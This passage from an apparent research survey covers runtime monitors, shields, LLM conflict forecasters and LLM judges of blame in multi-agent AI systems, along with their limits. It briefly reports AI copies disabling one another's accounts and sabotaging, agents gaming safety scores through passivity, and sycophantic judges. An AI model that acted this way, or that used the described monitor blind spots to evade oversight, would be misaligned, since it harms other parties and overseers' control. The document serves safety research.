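A's monitor could still enforce a cooling-off rule, such as no new demands from A for a day after B makes a threat. If one company runs both agents, it can also monitor B and block the attack.

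When a rule against fighting has no end date, the monitor's verdict normally stays at "not yet known" for as long as peace lasts. A rule that only forbids fighting before a contract expires lets the monitor report "satisfied" on the expiry date if no fighting has occurred.

### Comparing what happened with what did not

Whether a fight counts as a costly conflict depends on which other outcomes were possible. Suppose a low-cost B fights over A's demand for 75 units. The fight counts if A could have demanded 55 instead. It doesn't count if the platform allows only a 75/25 split, because B prefers the fight to its 25 units and so no available outcome is better for both. The trace is the same in both cases, so a monitor that has access only to the trace cannot distinguish them.

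Clarkson and Schneider call rules about a system's whole set of possible traces hyperproperties. A standard example is the rule that secret inputs must not affect what the public sees. Whether one run is acceptable under this rule depends on what the system shows in other runs with different secrets. For some hyperproperties, a violation consists of a pair of finite traces.

Costly conflict looks similar, since the evidence for it would be two runs, one of which both sides prefer. Let $T$ be the set of runs that A and B can produce from a given starting point, and let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be their payoffs. The rule would then be that $T$ contains no two runs $t$ and $t'$ with

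$$u_A(t') > u_A(t) \quad\text{and}\quad u_B(t') > u_B(t)$$

The fit is imperfect because, as Clarkson and Schneider prove, removing traces from a system never breaks a rule of this kind. If A and B are so hostile that they always fight in the same way, $T$ contains no peaceful run to compare with the fight, and the system passes. If we add every feasible run to $T$, including those the agents would never choose, then any system in which an avoidable fight is possible fails, even if the agents never fight.

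The definition compares what the agents do with what they could have done. If somebody supplies a complete list of feasible outcomes with every agent's payoffs, the comparison becomes a lookup, and a monitor can check each run by itself. *Mind or Message?* had such a list for its negotiations.

Where there is no list, a company could run tests. Clarkson and Schneider describe an observer who may reset a system and rerun it. With copies of A and B, the company could try the demand for 75, reset both copies and try 55. If the first run ends in a fight and the second in a deal that both prefer, the pair of runs shows that the loss was avoidable. If the company finds no better run, there might still be one that it did not try.

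A monitor that watches one run at a time cannot reliably check every rule that compares two runs of an AI agent. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves for one such rule that a single-run monitor that never raises a false alarm detects no violations.

Limits on risk also concern many runs. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on a system's average response time over all its runs. No finite record can prove that a system violates this limit, because enough quick responses later could bring the average down. A rule that at most 1% of A's demands may lead to a fight has the same form. One fight after a 1% forecast may be bad luck, so a monitor would need many similar cases to tell whether the forecasts were too low.

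### What the agents could have brought about

A judgement of blame may depend on whether A could have kept the peace alone. This is a strategic property, meaning a property about what an agent or group can bring about. Logicians write

$$\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle\, \psi$$

for "A has a strategy that achieves $\psi$ whatever the others do". To check such a claim, a program has to follow every response that B might make, and the possible futures branch at each one. A monitor observes a single path through these branches. (Tests over equilibria also examine the branches, but they need a model of the game.)

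Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, worked out what a monitor can still conclude. Suppose the goal is for A and B to sign a deal by Friday:

- If they sign, the monitor has shown that all the agents together can reach a deal. A might not have been able to secure one alone.
- If they do not sign, the monitor has shown that a deal is not guaranteed without cooperation. A might still have had a strategy that would have secured one.

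Neither result settles whether A could have succeeded alone, which is what the judge of blame wants to know.

Ferrando and Malvone therefore combine monitoring with model checking, in which a program examines a model of the system in advance. No algorithm can answer every strategic question about agents that lack some information and remember the past. Their tool looks for parts of the model where the agents have full information, checks what it can there, and leaves the rest to monitors. In tests on randomly generated models, 10,000 for each level of hidden information, it reached a definite verdict more than 80% of the time. Results may differ on real systems, and some of the verdicts answer only the easier question of what all the agents could achieve together.

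### Assumptions and early warnings

A monitor can enforce more if its developer can rule out some traces. Basin and colleagues define enforceability relative to the set of possible traces. For example, the rule that treats any demand below 60 as safe lets A's monitor enforce "no fight" by blocking higher demands, as long as B never attacks for another reason.

Another option is to enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check in time. In Anthropic's server experiment, the operator could have paused every copy of the model as soon as one disabled another's account. That could have prevented the sabotage that followed, though not the first hostile act. Schneider points out that a stricter policy may also stop runs that the original policy allows. In the extreme case, it allows no runs at all. In the server experiment, the operator would sometimes pause all the work because a copy had removed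 an account that nobody used.

### Shields

A shield is a filter that removes unsafe actions from an agent's options. A developer computes it from a model of the system, working backwards from the bad states. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a state from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding the bad states, so it can block an action well before the one that would reach a bad state.

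With several agents, each shield has to allow for what the others may do. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a line of cars that must neither collide nor drift too far apart. No shield can guarantee that a car in the middle will keep a safe distance, because it cannot stop the car behind from hitting it, and a damaged car can no longer control its distance from the car in front. A suitable shield exists if the middle car may assume that the car behind will not hit it, and the car behind has a shield that guarantees this. Computing separate shields this way took seconds instead of hours.

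*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) starts from an example like the server game, in which the only unsafe result is that both agents go. Shields that must ensure safety whatever the other agent does have the same drawback as strict checkers, because they never allow either agent to go, even when the other yields.

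Their solution is a contract that gives each agent a promise to keep. If B's shield makes B yield, A's shield can let A go. The promises may depend on one another in a circle, so a program checks the whole contract before the agents start. Adalat and colleagues prove that the bad state never occurs if the contract passes this check and every agent stays within its shield.

In three of the six environments used to test the method, the safety rule allowed no ordinary set of independent shields. In one of the three, a runner has to pass through doors that two other agents hold open by standing on plates. The runner must always be able to get back, so it cannot safely enter unless the others guarantee that they will stay on their plates until it reaches the goal.

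Two other papers extend shields to harder settings. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers agents that each see only part of their surroundings, and reports no collisions with its best combinations of shield and learned behaviour. *VACS* (2026) builds shields for agents that reason together in text. Each shield relies on the other agents to obey their own shields, and it abstains if it finds no approved action. Abstaining helps only if doing nothing is safe, and it isn't safe when A's silence would lead B to try to take everything.

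The agents in Adalat and colleagues' tests shared a reward, so they had no reason to disagree about which contract to use. A and B would disagree in the server game, and the proof does not determine which contract they should use because both are safe. If B belongs to another company, A also needs some assurance that B has a shield and cannot switch it off. Without it, A's shield has to allow for the possibility that B goes, so it can approve only yielding.

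## How well language models judge and forecast conflict

A monitor or shield that blocks threats must be able to recognise them, and for free text that usually requires a trained model. Researchers have measured the accuracy of such models most thoroughly on forecasting whether an online discussion will end in a personal attack.

### Forecasting an attack before it happens

Recognising an attack is much easier than predicting one. In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) trained a small language model on discussions between Wikipedia editors, half of which ended in an attack. The model classified 95.5% of discussions correctly when given the full text and 65.4% when the last comment was left out, compared with 50% for guessing.

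*Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) gave the task its present form. In one of its examples, two editors argue about when a Belgian political crisis began. One keeps asking for a source and the other keeps dismissing the question. No single comment is offensive, but a reader can sense that the exchange is going badly.

A forecaster reads such a discussion one comment at a time and decides after each whether to raise an alarm. The number of comments left is unknown, a difficulty called the unknown horizon. Waiting gives the forecaster more evidence, but the attack may come before it raises an alarm. Earlier programs avoided the problem by treating the time of the attack as known, or by reading only a fixed number of opening comments.

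Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil trained their model, CRAFT, on about a million unlabelled discussions to learn how discussions develop, and then on a few thousand labelled ones to forecast attacks. Its warnings came an average of about three comments before the attack. They paired each discussion that ended in an attack with a civil one from the same Wikipedia talk page to keep the model from simply learning which topics are heated. Their second dataset comes from the debate forum ChangeMyView and counts a discussion as derailed if a moderator removed a comment for being rude or hostile.

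For several years researchers tested their models in incompatible ways. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, then compared 13 models on an enlarged ChangeMyView dataset of 19,578 discussions, half of them civil. These are three of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8 | 81.1 | 55.5 |
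| RoBERTa-large | 68.6 | 73.4 | 36.1 |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0 | 76.1 | 34.2 |

Gemma2 had the highest accuracy of the 13. CRAFT caught more attacks than either of the newer models in the table, so the improvement since CRAFT came entirely from fewer false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a larger general-purpose model, a few worked examples, but it still predicted an attack in 73.6% of the Wikipedia discussions, although only half contained one. Forecasts made after the first two comments were hardly better than guessing, with the best method right 56.4% of the time. These models are all small or old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may do better.

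### How people compare

*Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) was the first study to measure how well people forecast whether a discussion will end in an attack. It used a game in which nine volunteers read ChangeMyView discussions one comment at a time. After each comment, they either raised an alarm or revealed the next one, and after each discussion they learned whether they had been right. Each volunteer played two main rounds of ten discussions, drawn from a pool of 84 in which about half ended in an attack.

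In the first round, people caught 48.9% of the attacks and had a false positive rate of 24.4%. In the second, they caught 55.6% with a false positive rate of 15.6%. Gemma2's false positive rate on the same discussions was 36.2%, but its overall accuracy was about the same as people's because they missed more attacks. The sample is small, and the 15.6% rate is about seven false alarms in 45 readings of civil discussions.

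Kim and colleagues measured tension by Gemma2's estimated probability of an attack. The volunteers raised alarms at a lower average tension (0.61) than the model did (0.72), but they were better at telling which tense moments would pass. Tension fell immediately after 61% of the model's alarms and 24% of the volunteers'. Because the model supplied the measure of tension, the 61% partly reflects how much its estimates fluctuate from one comment to the next.

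Kim and colleagues then gave the forecaster a way to wait. When the estimated risk passes the alarm threshold, a language model writes ten possible next replies and the forecaster scores the discussion again with each one added. If at least eight of the ten bring the risk back below the threshold, there seems to be a way out, so the system holds off until the next real comment arrives. The table compares this with Gemma2 alone and with a version that waits at random, again in per cent:

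| Method | Accuracy | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 alone | 70.9 | 76.1 | 34.3 |
| Waits if simulated replies are calm | 70.9 | 68.4 | 26.7 |
| Waits at random | 69.4 | 69.0 | 30.2 |

The simulated replies removed more than a fifth of the false alarms, but the system also missed more attacks. Raising Gemma2's threshold produces much of the same trade-off without simulation. When the researchers raised it to match the 26.7% false positive rate of the system with simulated replies, Gemma2 caught 66.8% of attacks, only 1.6 percentage points fewer than that system.

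Zhang and colleagues had reported a larger benefit from a similar idea. They generated five continuations of each Wikipedia discussion and took a majority vote on whether an attack would follow, which raised one model's accuracy from 64.5% to 71.4%. But their model always made its forecast just before the final comment. When Kim and colleagues tried majority voting without knowing when an attack might come, accuracy fell slightly, from 70.9% to 70.0%.

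A conflict checker could use the same method to simulate B's replies to A's demand, but the replies would have to be realistic. In Diplomacy, plans that worked against simulated opponents often failed against the actual ones.

### Other communities

A method tested on GitHub, a site where programmers discuss and share code, scored much higher than any of the 13 models did on ChangeMyView. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) had a language model summarise how the participants in a thread were treating one another, leaving out the technical content. The model then estimated from the summary alone how likely the thread was to turn toxic. With a threshold of 0.3, the best model correctly flagged 86.2% of 159 toxic threads and wrongly flagged 8 of 207 civil ones.

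The task was easier than monitoring live threads. The researchers left out 34 threads in which toxicity appeared without warning, and counting those as misses would lower the catch rate to about 71%. The model was also given each toxic thread up to the comment just before the first toxic one, a point that can't be identified in advance in a live thread. The results depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.5 instead of 0.3, the model caught only 47.8% of the toxic threads.

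On a separate set of 308 GitHub threads, the same method caught 84.6% of the toxic ones, and about a quarter of the threads it flagged were not toxic. Applying a forecaster to a different kind of community is harder, partly because heated political debates and heated arguments about software use very different words (Yuan, De Kock and Leckie, 2026, *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*). Yuan, De Kock and Leckie therefore also trained their forecasters to recognise what each comment does, such as complaining or criticising. A sarcastic "yeah, you're right" counts as disagreement. This training helped most when a forecaster had few examples to learn from or moved to another platform. A company that wanted to forecast disputes between AI agents would probably face both problems.

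### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Half of the discussions in the ChangeMyView tests end in an attack, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. Let $b$ be the share of discussions that end in an attack, $r$ the share of attacks that the forecaster catches and $f$ its false positive rate. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\Pr(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

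With the volunteers' second-round figures and $b = 0.5$, about 78% of alarms are right. Now suppose that only 2% of discussions end in an attack. Out of 10,000 discussions, 200 do and 9,800 do not. People would catch 111 of the attacks and raise 1,529 false alarms, so only about 7% of their alarms would be right. The other forecasters compare as follows, if their error rates stay the same:

| Forecaster | Attacks caught, of 200 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
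|---|---|---|---|
| People, second round | 111 | 1,529 | 7% |
| Gemma2 alone | 152 | 3,361 | 4% |
| Gemma2 with simulated replies | 137 | 2,617 | 5% |
| GitHub method, separate threads | 169 | 726 | 19% |

As with forecasts of war, accuracy alone means little, because a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 98% of the time. A forecaster that caught as many attacks as the volunteers did would need a false positive rate of about 1.1% for half of its alarms to be right.

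These figures may understate how well the forecasters perform. The civil discussions in the ChangeMyView tests came from the same posts as the ones with attacks, so they were probably more heated than average. Forecasters might raise fewer false alarms on calmer discussions.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still save a moderator time. With the volunteers' figures, the 1,640 flagged discussions contain 111 attacks, while the same number picked at random would contain about 33. But the alarms would be a bad basis for closing discussions automatically, because the program would close 1,529 civil ones and still miss 89 attacks.

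A forecaster's alarms are much more likely to be right where conflict is common. A's demand for 75 units leads to a fight 40% of the time. If a forecaster had the volunteers' error rates on such demands, about 70% of its alarms would be right. A company could therefore make better use of a forecaster by using it only on disputes that are already risky, such as those over a resource both sides need.

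### Guardrails that predict consequences

Some developers go further than alarms and let a forecast control what an AI agent may do. In these guardrails, a world model predicts what a proposed action will lead to. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three designs:

- With no prediction, the agent relies on its own judgement.
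- With advice, the agent may ask the world model about an action and is free to ignore the answer.
- With a gate, the world model checks actions before the agent takes them, and the system sends back any that it predicts will be unsafe.

One set of tests checked for violations of rules about tools and data in digital office work, such as publishing personal details despite a ban. The other checked for physical hazards in household tasks, such as cleaning a fan without turning it off first. Neither set tested for conflict between parties.

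For digital work, the table gives a score out of 100 for following the rules. For household tasks, it gives the percentage that the agent completed and that the tests confirmed as safe.

| Agent's model | Digital, no prediction | Digital, advice | Digital, gate | Household, no prediction | Household, advice | Household, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
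| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

The gate improved rule-following for all four models in digital work, but only for Gemini in household tasks. It also lowered GLM's score for completing digital work from 85.7 to 77.3. On average, agents with a gate used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as those without one in digital work, and about three times as many in household tasks.

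Advice did little to make agents' actions safer. In digital work, agents requested a prediction in 25% to 47% of runs, depending on the model. They nearly always changed their next action afterwards, but at most a fifth of the recorded changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

The predictions were also unreliable. Zhao and colleagues tested whether world models could predict which actions in recorded runs would be risky, up to six actions ahead. Several models identified a smaller share of the risky actions when predicting beyond the first action. Their accuracy sometimes stayed fairly steady despite this, because most actions are harmless.

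In another experiment, the researchers corrupted the predictions given to Qwen3.5-27B by replacing the world model's explanations with irrelevant text. The rule-following score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5 points. They conclude that agents can become safer without really using a prediction's content. But this test kept the verdict on each action, so the gate was still acting on a real forecast. The result is evidence that the explanations did not matter, but it is weaker evidence that the forecasts did not matter.

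They also reversed the verdicts, so that the gate blocked what looked safe and allowed what looked risky. The rule-following score rose to 90.1, higher than with correct verdicts, but task completion fell to 13.7 out of 100. An agent that finishes almost nothing has few chances to break a rule. A checker for conflict could also score well by making its agent too passive to provoke anyone.

### Asking a model who is at fault

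A checker based on blame has to judge the parties as well as make a forecast. Many researchers test this judgement with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe their own disputes and readers vote on who behaved badly. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that language models often excused people the readers had blamed.

A model may do this because it hears only one side. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four recent models 1,000 disputes in two versions, one told by each party. The models could say only whether the narrator was at fault. The first version came from the original poster, whom readers had cleared, and the second from the party at fault, so a consistent judge should not have cleared both.

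DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82.3% of disputes through the developer interface and in 43.0% through the consumer app. ChatGPT's bias differed in the opposite direction, with a rate 24.2 percentage points higher in the app. A developer who tests a judge through one interface therefore cannot assume that it behaves the same through another. The bias also matters for A's checker, which will usually receive the dispute as described by A's agent.

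Some of this tendency may come from the example answers that developers use to train a model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked a small model, SmolLM3, through its training. The share of its answers that validated a narrator whom readers had blamed rose from 4.7% to 62.0% after training on example answers. It then fell to 52.1% after training on preferences between answers, the stage that people often suspect of making models flatter their users.

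How someone tells the story also affects the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, rewrote 2,939 disputes from the same forum without changing the underlying conflict, and asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to judge them. Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as often as verdicts changed when the models were asked the same question again. Retelling the dispute from another point of view, such as the third person, changed 24.3% of verdicts.

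In one dispute, a man questions whether his anxious girlfriend should drink tea with caffeine. Three of the four models first said that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Across all the disputes, the models changed verdicts that nobody was at fault 54.0% of the time, verdicts that everyone was at fault 50.6% of the time, and verdicts against the other party only 8.9% of the time. Their verdicts were therefore least stable where a test of blame is hardest to apply.

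The prompt's format also affected the verdicts. van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried three formats that all asked for a verdict from the same list, and the verdicts matched across formats only 67.6% of the time. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts on unedited disputes but only 11% of Claude 3.7's. Models that reason at length before answering were not clearly more consistent.

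LLM judges can also misread a party's reasons. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses, much as B does with A's demand. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) describes language models that played this game with assigned beliefs, such as selflessness. When a selfless player was also told to maximise its own share, its reasoning often contradicted itself. Human raters noticed the contradictions, but the LLM judge kept rating the reasoning as consistent, in some cases against all three raters.

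### Which uses the evidence supports

The evidence best supports using a forecaster to decide what a person should look at first. Tran and colleagues recommend using their models with human supervision, not as fully autonomous systems. A person reviewing a flagged message can check facts that the model lacks, such as what the two sides had agreed beforehand. But reviewers should not assume that unflagged messages are safe, because even the volunteers missed almost half of the attacks.

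Ranking drafts is another reasonable use for a language model. If A's agent has written three versions of a demand, all three would go to the same B in the same dispute, so the model can pick the wording least likely to cause a fight without an estimate of how common fights are. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists known biases that could distort the ranking, including preferences for longer answers and for answers in a particular position. A developer can reduce the effect of position by repeating the comparison in a different order, and can keep the drafts to a similar length. The case for ranking is still indirect, since none of these studies checked whether the drafts a model preferred led to fewer attacks.

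An LLM judge's average rating over many samples is more reliable than its rating of a single sample. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared LLM judges with human raters on 300 samples of model behaviour. The correlation for individual samples ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averaging the ratings for each of the 25 models improved the correlation substantially. A company could use a judge's average ratings to compare two versions of an agent over hundreds of negotiations, provided that people check a sample of the ratings.

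The evidence does not support letting a judge decide alone who provoked a fight, or letting a forecaster block ordinary messages without review. To assign blame, a developer could at least give the judge each party's account separately and accept a verdict only when the two answers are consistent. With DeepSeek's API, that rule would have sent more than four in five of Klem and Peters's disputes to a person.
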